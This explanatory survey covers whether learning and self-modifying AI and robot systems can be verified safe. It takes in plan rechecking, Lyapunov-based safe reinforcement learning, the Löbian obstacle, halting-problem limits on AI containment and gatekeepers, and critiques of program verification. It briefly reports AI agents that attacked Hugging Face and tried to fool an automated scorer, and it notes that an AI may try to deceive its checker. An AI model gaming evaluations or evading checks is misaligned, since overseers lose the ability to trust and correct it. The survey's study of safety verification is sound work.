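For changes without a guarantee, Gordon developed methods that recheck only what a change could have affected. She later explained in an interview with Muehlhauser that if learning replaces "move from location 3 to location 4" with "move from location 3 to location 6", there is little reason to recheck parts of the plan that don't depend on that move.

Her fastest method for liveness handles one kind of change, in which learning adds an allowed action to an existing transition. To check the promise about deliveries, it makes two comparisons and rejects the change if either fails. If the old action was "the lander receives", the new one must be too, because an earlier delivery may depend on it. The new action must also not be a delivery by the far rover, since nothing guarantees that the lander will receive afterwards. The comparisons take the same time however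 large the plan is.

Gordon tested this method on randomly generated plans that satisfied the property before the change. She ran 30 tests, six for each of five liveness properties, and each test combined three plans of 45 states. A complete recheck averaged about 48 minutes on a workstation of the time. The fast method took six millionths of a second, so it was almost half a billion times faster.

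The comparison overstates the fast method's advantage. The fast method gives a single verdict on the change, whereas the complete recheck found every violation, an average of 12,553 per test, and each one can set off a further search. In another experiment, Gordon redirected one transition at random, and none of these changes caused a violation. The complete recheck for liveness then took only 0.77 seconds. A more general method, which rechecks everything that could come after the change, took 0.09 seconds, about eight times faster. On the tests that produced the half-billion figure, this general method took 40 minutes, and the difference from the complete recheck's 48 minutes could be due to chance.

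The fast method also raises many false alarms, which made up half of its verdicts on the 45-state plans and a third on the 25-state plans. In each case it rejects a safe change, but it never accepts one that breaks the property. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate the false alarms, since it can try one change after another until the method accepts one. But the method will never accept some useful changes. For example, it would reject any change that lets the far rover deliver in a new situation, even if the lander always received the samples afterwards.

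Gordon's plans do not include probabilities. Because the properties she verifies have no deadlines, her methods can show that a gripper eventually opens but not that it opens within a second, which matters more for the child's safety. She told Muehlhauser that her test plans were tiny compared with those real agents would use, and that in her experience formal methods were hard to scale up to complex problems. Over her career she came to favour checks that run while the system is operating, the direction NASA researchers had taken.

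### A quantity that must keep falling

Gordon's model checker needs a finite number of states, but the position and speed of a robot's arm vary continuously. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) offered a method for such machines that requires no rechecking. They presented an early version the same year at an AAAI symposium on safe learning agents at Stanford.

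In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for the results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that have worked best. It must sometimes try actions that look worse, to find out whether they are better than they seem. A robot that learns this way can therefore do damage while it learns, and it may start to behave badly again after a period of behaving well.

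Perkins and Barto control this risk with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of a system a number that keeps falling as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling across a floor is an example. Friction keeps reducing it, so the ball must eventually stop, even if nobody can predict where.

Let T be the set of states the robot should reach, and let L be a function that is positive everywhere outside T. Suppose every action available to the robot either takes it into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Then from any state s outside T, the robot reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. If it took longer, L would fall to zero or below while the robot was still outside T, which is impossible because L is positive there. For example, if L(s) is 10 and Δ is 0.5, the robot takes at most 20 steps.

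The proof makes no assumption about how the robot chooses among its actions. The robot may choose at random, follow a trained neural network or change its policy every minute. Learning can't invalidate the proof, because learning changes only the robot's choices and the proof covers every choice it could make.

Perkins and Barto tried this on a simulated pendulum that starts hanging down and must end up balanced upright. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the program must swing it back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has an energy of 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it stands upright, so they used 2 minus the energy as L. They designed two ways of pushing the pendulum that always raise its energy by some minimum amount, and let one program choose only between these. Other programs had more freedom and weaker guarantees. Perkins and Barto trained each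 program over 20,000 attempts and repeated the process 25 times. After each attempt, they tested the program with its learning and random exploration switched off.

| Actions available to the program | Success in first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pushes that raise the energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| The same, plus constant pushes in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
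| Only constant pushes | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The program with the guarantee succeeded in every test and never took longer than 35.2 seconds. Each of the others reached the 900-second time limit in at least one test. The guarantee also kept the pendulum's energy from exceeding 2, so it could not swing fast enough to damage its equipment.

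In the end, though, the guaranteed program was the slowest, taking about 12% longer than the program with the fewest restrictions. A pendulum gains little energy while it is moving slowly, as it must when it changes direction, so pushing against its motion to turn it around sooner saves time overall. But pushing against the motion briefly lowers the pendulum's energy, which the guarantee doesn't allow.

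A household robot would face the same difficulty. If it is carrying a cup to a shelf, L could be its distance from the shelf. But if a child runs in front of it, the robot should back away, which increases that distance. An engineer would have to find a better function, and there is no general recipe for finding one. Perkins and Barto also had to weaken the guarantee for systems subject to random disturbances. If such a system always has some minimum chance of making progress, and L has an upper limit, the system reaches T with probability 1, but there is no time by which it is guaranteed to arrive.

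### Machines that rewrite themselves

In Gordon's cycle, learning changes the plan but never the model checker. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its software, its surroundings and its utility, the quantity it should maximise. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would yield more expected utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite.

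Each rewrite is therefore an improvement, provided that the axioms are true and the utility reflects what people want, so Wiener's warning about misstated purposes still applies. The proofs are also very hard to find. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues judged it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber proposed, but it keeps versions that do well on programming tests instead of requiring proofs.

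*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, identifies a deeper difficulty. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T now stand for a consistent system of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

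Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it is considering replacing itself with a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. Before approving the successor, the machine must prove in T that every action the successor takes will be safe.
3. The obvious way to do this is to prove, for every possible b, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
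4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for those actions that it can already prove safe.

The machine would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, but a more capable successor is useful because it will find actions its predecessor has not thought of. The machine could instead approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T can prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor could then approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded them as only a partial solution, and they left the case of machines that reason with probabilities largely open.

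Their argument applies to the plan of Yampolskiy and Fox, who wanted each generation of a self-improving machine to prove that the next is safe. The successor may still be safe even though its predecessor can't prove it, and people outside the machine can assume that T is sound, as mathematicians routinely do with arithmetic. The lander avoids the obstacle because its model checker examines every state that the new plan can reach, without relying on any reasoning by the plan.

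### When every weight changes

Gordon's methods are fast because learning changes one transition and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and one training step usually changes all of them slightly. Each weight can affect the network's output in many situations.

Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, which it multiplies by the distance in metres to the nearest person to set the speed of a robot's arm in metres per second. A rule limits the speed to 0.3 when somebody is within half a metre. The network obeys the rule, because the arm moves at 0.25 or less within that distance. Its makers then train it further in rooms where the nearest person is always at least three metres away and faster work earns a higher reward, and the weight rises to 0.7. The arm now moves at 0.35 metres per second when somebody is half a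 metre away, which breaks the rule, although nobody came that close during the new training.

An engineer can recheck the rule in seconds when the system has only one weight. A vision-language-action model may have billions of weights, and it takes camera images and sentences as input. It has no separate part that an engineer can exclude from the check as unaffected. Training also differs from Gordon's deletions because it can make new behaviour possible while suppressing old behaviour.

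Perkins and Barto's approach carries over better, because their proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses among actions. If every action on the menu is safe in the robot's current situation, a neural network can choose from it and keep learning. For a robot that clears tables, however, somebody would have to design a menu that is safe around knives, candles and children and still lets the robot do its job.

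A manufacturer can also freeze the weights before selling the robot, so that a proof or test result still applies to the network that controls it. But at the next software update, the manufacturer must either repeat the proof or test or show that the old evidence is still valid.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, considered how to make a safety case for a system that keeps learning. A conventional safety case depends on predictions about how the system will behave, and it weakens when these stop being true. They propose arguing instead that the system is always in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or already in one. The structure resembles Gordon's cycle of adapting and rechecking. But Bragg and Habli leave open what evidence would support each claim, and the hardest claim to support for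 a neural network is that a change introduces no new hazardous behaviour. They also warn that too many constraints might prevent a robot from discovering a safer way to act than its designers had thought of.

### Training robots to stay within a limit

Researchers who can't prove that a trained network is safe can at least include safety in its training. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) does this with a standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process. The program receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe events, and it looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Chow and colleagues wanted the program to respect the limit during training as well as afterwards, and they too used Lyapunov functions to do this.

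A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever its arm hits somebody, and the limit is 0.01 per task. A robot that hits somebody once in every 100 tasks meets the limit exactly, and if it does 20 tasks a day, it will hit somebody about every five days. A safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense would rule out even one hit. Setting the limit to zero would also rule out hits, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it has probability zero of occurring. But a training program estimates the average from a finite number of attempts, and the estimate can be zero even when the true average isn't.

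*SafeVLA* (2025), from Peking University, applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot in simulated homes. The paper reported that this reduced a cumulative measure of safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, and that the robot completed its tasks slightly more often. This is good evidence that constrained training can make a model safer without making it less useful. However, if the earlier method had scored 50 on that measure over 100 tasks, the new one would still score about 8.

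Even a cost of zero in such a test would not prove that the robot is safe. The test covers only a sample of simulated rooms and instructions, and the network may respond differently to a room slightly unlike those in the sample. The cost also includes only the kinds of event that the researchers chose to penalise, so it would not include a hazard they left out, such as the candle under the curtain. If the manufacturer later trains the robot to fold laundry as well, the training will change the network, and the test result will describe only the old version.

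## Whether any general procedure can certify AI systems as safe

If every software update can undo the evidence that a robot is safe, its manufacturer would like a checker that reads any new version of the software and always correctly determines whether it is safe. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no such checker can work for every program. The proof is short, and since 2006 several writers have applied it or related results to AI, often drawing conclusions that go further than the proof does.

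### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. For some programs, nobody knows whether they halt. According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose a program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops when it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program halts only if the conjecture is false, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it.

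The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose somebody has written a program H that always does this correctly in finite time. They could then use H to write another program, Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Contrary takes the text of a program p as its input.
2. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input.
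3. If H answers "halts", Contrary runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", Contrary halts.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But running a program can't confirm that it never halts, because it might stop at the next step. No other method can confirm this for every program that runs forever. If one could, it could be run alongside the program, and one of the two would always produce an answer, which would solve the halting problem.

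### From halting to harm

Suppose the household robot receives a program that runs a computation C, which cannot move anything itself, and then swings the carving knife when C finishes. The robot swings the knife if and only if C halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program obeys the rule "never swing the knife" could therefore tell, for every C, whether C halts. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

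*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that must never open a safe. The program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. It is a few lines long and easy to read, but it obeys the rule only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that people could realistically run, but nobody can currently prove that it is safe.

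In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

To see why, consider a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose it has the property, and let Q be a program that lacks it. Now write a program that runs C silently and, if C halts, behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if C runs forever, because it then behaves like the silent program, and lacks the property if C halts, because it then behaves like Q. A perfect checker for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem. If the silent program lacks the property instead, the same argument works with a Q that has it.

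These proofs rule out only a checker that handles every possible program, including programs with unlimited memory and running time, judges programs by their behaviour rather than by how they are written, and never makes a mistake or answers "unsure".

### How the argument reached AI

In a related theorem published in 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that Gödel's theorem limits what mathematics can establish about programs that learn to predict, once those programs exceed a moderate level of complexity.

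At about the same time, Legg sketched a proof on his blog that nobody could prove an advanced AI to be friendly to people. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*, the sketch "wasn't solid". A reader who commented on that post understood Legg to be arguing that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem prevents. The reader objected that a proof could simply assume that the AI is powerful and show that it is then safe. The objection is a good one, because it is possible to prove that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed without proving that the robot is intelligent.

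In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy called for proofs that each generation of a self-improving machine is safe, but he later collected reasons to doubt that such proofs could give certainty. His *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) cites Rodd's 1995 paper, "Safe AI – is this possible?". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argued that people can verify intelligent agents only to a limited extent, just as they can be only probabilistically confident that a long mathematical proof or large program is correct.

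*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 impossibility claims from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI, and notes whether each has been proved. It classes Rice's theorem as proved, the claim that people cannot control AI as proved only under "degenerate conditions" and without full rigour, and the claim that nobody can fully explain an AI's decisions as unproved. It concludes that the limits of deduction rule out "100%-guarantees" of security, though risk can be tolerable without such guarantees.

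Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known use of the halting problem in this debate in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; later version published in a journal in 2021). They use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume the best case, in which people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. They call a machine "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

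Such a strategy needs a function that decides whether a program R will harm people when given the state of the world D as input. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then performs a harmful act, and conclude that no such function can exist. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

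The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, because the definition of "containable" requires the strategy to let every harmless program act. A strategy that blocks every program it cannot clear would never let a harmful one through, so it would contain the machine in the ordinary sense, but it fails the definition because it also blocks some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention complete isolation as an option but object that people would lose the machine's benefits.

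The assumption about simulation is also weaker than it looks, because a machine's ability to run any program doesn't determine which programs it will run or what they can do to the world. An ordinary laptop can simulate any program, given enough memory, but people can still be confident that a laptop with no motors will not swing a knife.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered limiting the machine to programs that people can verify. They rejected this because they want the machine to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they think need unrestricted programs. But even if finding a solution takes an unrestricted program, the solution itself may still be verifiable. For example, Rushby's balance check for cargo plans works regardless of how the planner found the plan.

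They also illustrate how hard such questions are with very small abstract computers. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 five-state machines never halt, but nobody had been able to prove it for any of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of these cases with a computer-checked proof. No procedure answers the halting question for all machines, but people can sometimes answer it for every machine in a limited class, though this took decades even for machines with five states.

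### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle, a computer scientist at Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, examined separately whether a checker can confirm that a program breaks a rule and whether it can confirm that the program obeys it. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it needs, but each decision requires a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program opens a safe is the number of steps the program takes to open it. The gatekeeper can check this by running the program for that many steps in isolation.

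Pérez-Acle applied this to three rules:

| Rule | Does every violation have a certificate? | Does every case of compliance have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If every program that never opens the safe had a certificate, then a program that runs C and opens the safe afterwards would have one whenever C runs forever. Somebody could then confirm that C never halts by trying every possible certificate in turn, which is impossible for the reason given earlier.

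The rule about secrets is harder to check because it compares two runs. Suppose a program publishes "0" when it holds one secret, but runs C before publishing "0" when it holds the other. If C halts, the two reports are the same. If C runs forever, the second report stays empty, and a reader can tell which secret the program holds. Confirming this leak requires confirming that C never halts. Compliance can't be certified in general either, because two reports that agree so far may still differ later.

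A program that has answered a million requests may fail to answer the next one, and a request unanswered for a year may still get an answer. So compliance with the third rule cannot always be certified, and neither can a violation. This rule resembles the clause in Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to allow harm by doing nothing. Pérez-Acle points out that such duties to act are harder to certify than bans.

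He also proved which rules of this kind can be confirmed by evidence. For every program that obeys a rule to have a certificate, some finite record of each program's visible behaviour must be enough to establish that it obeys, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require visible actions where they can, such as calling an audit program before changing any data. But such a rule can't replace a ban, because nothing a program does later can count against it. A robot could call the audit program, swing the knife and still have obeyed the rule.

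For any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that it will never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program. No such certificate can therefore exist, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. The program is longer than the gatekeeper's own code by a fixed amount. For four simple gatekeepers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle built these programs with an extra 938 to 949 characters.

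Pérez-Acle's result implies that every such gatekeeper fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, but not that any of these would be useful. Little is lost if a gatekeeper rejects a program that only searches for its own certificate. His paper is a preprint, so it appeared without peer review, and some of its cross-references are missing. But the proofs of the results described so far are short and use standard constructions that a reader can check.

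### What a time limit changes

If the rule covers only the first T steps of a program, a checker can always find the right answer by running the program in isolation for T steps and checking whether it opens the safe. This takes as long as running the program, which raises the question of whether a checker could be faster by analysing the code.

Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can do much better on every program. For any checker, somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. A checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about the program written against it, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about T steps.

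He also tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were always wrong. One of the seven ran the program for half the limit, so with a limit of 1,024 steps it stopped after 512 and approved a program that opened the safe at step 515. Another rejected everything and was wrong only because the program written to defeat it then did nothing, a mistake that would make a robot less useful but not more dangerous.

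Checking a robot's program can take far more computation than running it once. Pérez-Acle's rule about the safe concerns a single run with a fixed input, but a robot receives different sensor readings in every room. If a sensor can give ten readings at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Unless a checker can rule out many of them together, it has to test the program on each one.

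### Random programs and programs written to deceive

The proofs show that some programs defeat every checker, but they don't show how common such programs are. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them opened the safe at some point. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps, approved it if the safe was still closed, and counted how many unsafe programs he had approved.

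Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, one of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed only two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs tended to need longer tests. Of the programs that opened the safe, 99% of the shortest did so by step 3 and 99% of the longest by step 21.

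However long the tests for the rule about secrets ran, they wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on the programs' length. All the programs that the longest tests wrongly rejected published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other, so the two looked different.

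Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from programs written to defeat a checker and is rare among ordinary programs. His experiment supports this for random programs of up to 24 instructions. However, he left out the programs whose long-term behaviour he couldn't determine, and these may include the ones that open the safe very late.

A developer cannot assume that programs written by an AI will be as easy to check as random ones, because the AI may try to deceive the checker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had tried to fool an automated scorer. A program can also pass a long test even if nobody wrote it to deceive. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program passed tests of up to a million steps. For comparison, he wrote a program that opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

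### Undecidable or merely expensive

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs on a fixed input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore run it for that long and be certain of the answer, so the question is decidable for every real computer.

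The check may still take far too long to be useful. A program with only 100 bits of memory, enough to store about 12 characters of text, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. Going through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. Most programs with so little memory can be checked in far fewer steps, and the robot's speed governor and Gordon's plans were small enough to check completely.

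Pérez-Acle writes that "finite does not mean feasible", and suggests that checking a machine with m bits of memory can take on the order of 2ᵐ steps. His proof doesn't quite establish this, because it concerns checkers that must judge how every program behaves over 2ᵐ steps, and the program that defeats such a checker may need more than m bits of memory while it runs the checker. For programs limited to m bits, he proves only that the checker needs roughly as much memory as they do. Computer scientists widely expect checking these programs to take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

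In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) bases a case against safe AI on the computing time needed to check it. He claims that checking the safety of a sufficiently flexible AI system is "coNP-complete". For problems of this kind, a counterexample is easy to verify once found, but every known method of ruling out counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a robot's safety depends on 100 yes-or-no facts about a room. If somebody names a dangerous combination, an engineer can quickly confirm that it is dangerous. To show that no combination is dangerous, she might have to go through about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. Such problems are still decidable, and practical programs solve many large instances quickly.

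Yao nevertheless concludes that no AI system could ever count as a safety-critical system in the traditional engineering sense. This doesn't follow from how hard checking is in the worst case. He also argues from what he calls the "Enumeration Paradox": people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to make the result safe they would need examples that only a complete list could supply. However, some tasks that are hard to describe have simple safety rules. For example, an engineer can easily write down a speed limit for a robot arm that picks up plates, even though nobody can write down how to recognise a plate in every photograph.

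Yao also argues that safe systems are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But engineers don't choose systems at random. If they build in a cap on the arm's speed, the arm stays under it whatever the neural network's weights are. Another reason not to rely on the paper's broader claims is that it is a preprint, and Yao says a computer check of its main theorems is still in progress.

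Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws a more careful conclusion from similar results. He reports, for example, a 2026 finding by Agarwal on how hard it is to check that a system meets a given requirement for every possible input. The check is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution if the system is a neural network that processes each input in a fixed number of steps, and it is undecidable for AI systems that can run any program. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he thinks they limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying AI systems wherever people might use them.

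### Programs built to be checked

A manufacturer needs a checker that approves the programs its robots have to run and never approves an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker can do this, and always finish, exactly when a decidable set of programs includes all the necessary ones and no unsafe ones. The set can leave out other safe programs, so the checker doesn't have to give a correct verdict on every program that anyone could write.

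Such checkers are already in use. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through eBPF, which admits only programs it can prove safe and therefore rejects some safe ones. With another method, called proof-carrying code, each program has to come with a safety proof, so the computer only has to check the proof rather than find one itself.

A crude checker may reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five states in a simple model and approved only those that contained no instruction to open the safe. This test approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. He leaves open whether anyone can find a suitable set of programs for a real application.

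Developers can also design a system so that they can prove it obeys a rule. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a version of which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, recommends this approach. Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always produces acceptable outputs. But developers can start with a finite set of operations that they have proved to obey a rule, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. This lets them build infinitely many different systems that obey the rule.

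Melo and colleagues apply this to halting. An ordinary neural network consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, each of which finishes, so the whole network always finishes too. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 10,000 bits, which means 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs to test.

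They therefore suggest checking each output while the system is running. A "judge function" tests whether the output is acceptable, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a default that the function accepts. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network produces 1.3, a final step can cut this to 1, so that the result is always a valid probability. The method works for any system that always produces an output, whatever the network has learned.

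Safety then depends entirely on the judge function, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty. A judge function that examines one output at a time can miss harm that results from several outputs together. For example, a robot might put a lit candle on a windowsill while the curtain is open and then close the curtain. Each action could look acceptable by itself, but together they could start a fire.

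Running a system repeatedly in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, can also remove the guarantee that it halts. Melo and colleagues propose restoring this guarantee with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They point out that this makes the agent's safety decidable but doesn't ensure it. For a robot, the final state must also be safe, since a gripper must not stop while closed on a child's hand.

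Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the question to finite machines doesn't make general certification possible. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking any single finite machine is possible in principle, but argues that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many machines, and a guarantee would have to cover them all.

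Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only if there is no limit on the size of these machines. A robot with fixed memory can't turn into an arbitrarily large machine, although there may be far too many machines it could turn into to check one by one. Its designers can also restrict the changes it may make to itself.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that automatic certification can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. His argument applies Rice's theorem to changes. It shows that no checker can judge every possible change to every possible system, but not that every change is beyond checking. Gordon's theorem about deletions, for example, covers changes that alter a machine's behaviour but need no new check.

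## What a proof says about a physical machine

A manufacturer that builds its robot's software from parts it can check may be able to prove that the software never commands the wheels to turn while the camera detects someone in the way. That proof covers only the commands, and safety also depends on whether the brakes grip and whether the camera detects everyone who is there. From 1979 to 1989, computer scientists and philosophers argued about how much a proof about a program is worth once the program controls a physical machine. In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed extending such proofs to the machine's surroundings.

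### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), three American computer scientists predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main reason was that mathematicians need more than a published proof to believe a theorem. They explain it to colleagues, referee it, find other proofs and use it in their own work, and they discover mistakes along the way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before another mathematician found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group obtained contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the Americans.

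De Millo and his co-authors thought that proofs about programs would never get this attention. The proof for even a small program can take dozens of pages of dull substitutions, which nobody would read for pleasure or borrow for other work. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version may not apply to another that differs by a single line. The specifications of real programs are long and peculiar. For example, the payroll of the French railways needed more than 3,000 rates of pay.

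The three also imagined an automatic verifier. A programmer submits 300 lines of code and returns some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program meets its specification, but not how safe it is, within what limits it will work, or what will happen outside them. De Millo and colleagues feared that he would stop taking precautions anyway. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

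One reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed "completely" in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and could not recall any case where a proof would have been useful. Leslie Lamport, who had described safety and liveness properties two years earlier, wrote a critical *Letter to the Editor* in the same issue. He later commented that the three had made some excellent observations but set up a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it. He admitted that there had been quite a few such enthusiasts.

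The three wrongly predicted that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay defending proofs about physical systems, points out that developers have verified microkernels, the small central programs of some operating systems, and can rule out whole classes of software error in them. But a programmer who receives that message still has to find out what the program will do outside its specification.

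### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, tells the story in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a conference of physicians on accidental nuclear war. He argues that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

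Smith starts from the way people write programs. A programmer first forms a model of the problem, which includes some features of the world and leaves out the rest, because nobody could reason about everything at once. A model for drug doses might include the patient's weight but not his taste in music. But actions affect the whole world, including the parts that the model omits. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal and therefore often miss bicycles. A proof of correctness shows that the program fits the model. Nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world, so a program proved correct may still not do what people intend.

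The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of the specification. A program that met such a specification would still have reported an attack with the same confidence.

Smith acknowledges that a machine can sometimes discover its own mistakes. A factory robot can use force sensors to check whether it has gripped a wheel, and try again if it hasn't. This works only where the first mistake does little harm. A household robot can learn from failing to pick up a spoon, but it shouldn't rely on collisions to locate a two-year-old, because the first one could hurt her.

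### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further. In *Program verification*, subtitled "the very idea", he argued that the project was impossible in principle. His argument has three premises:

1. Program verification is meant to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. A proof can give certainty about an algorithm, because an algorithm is an abstract, logical structure.
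3. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process behaves only through experience, which never gives certainty.

Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

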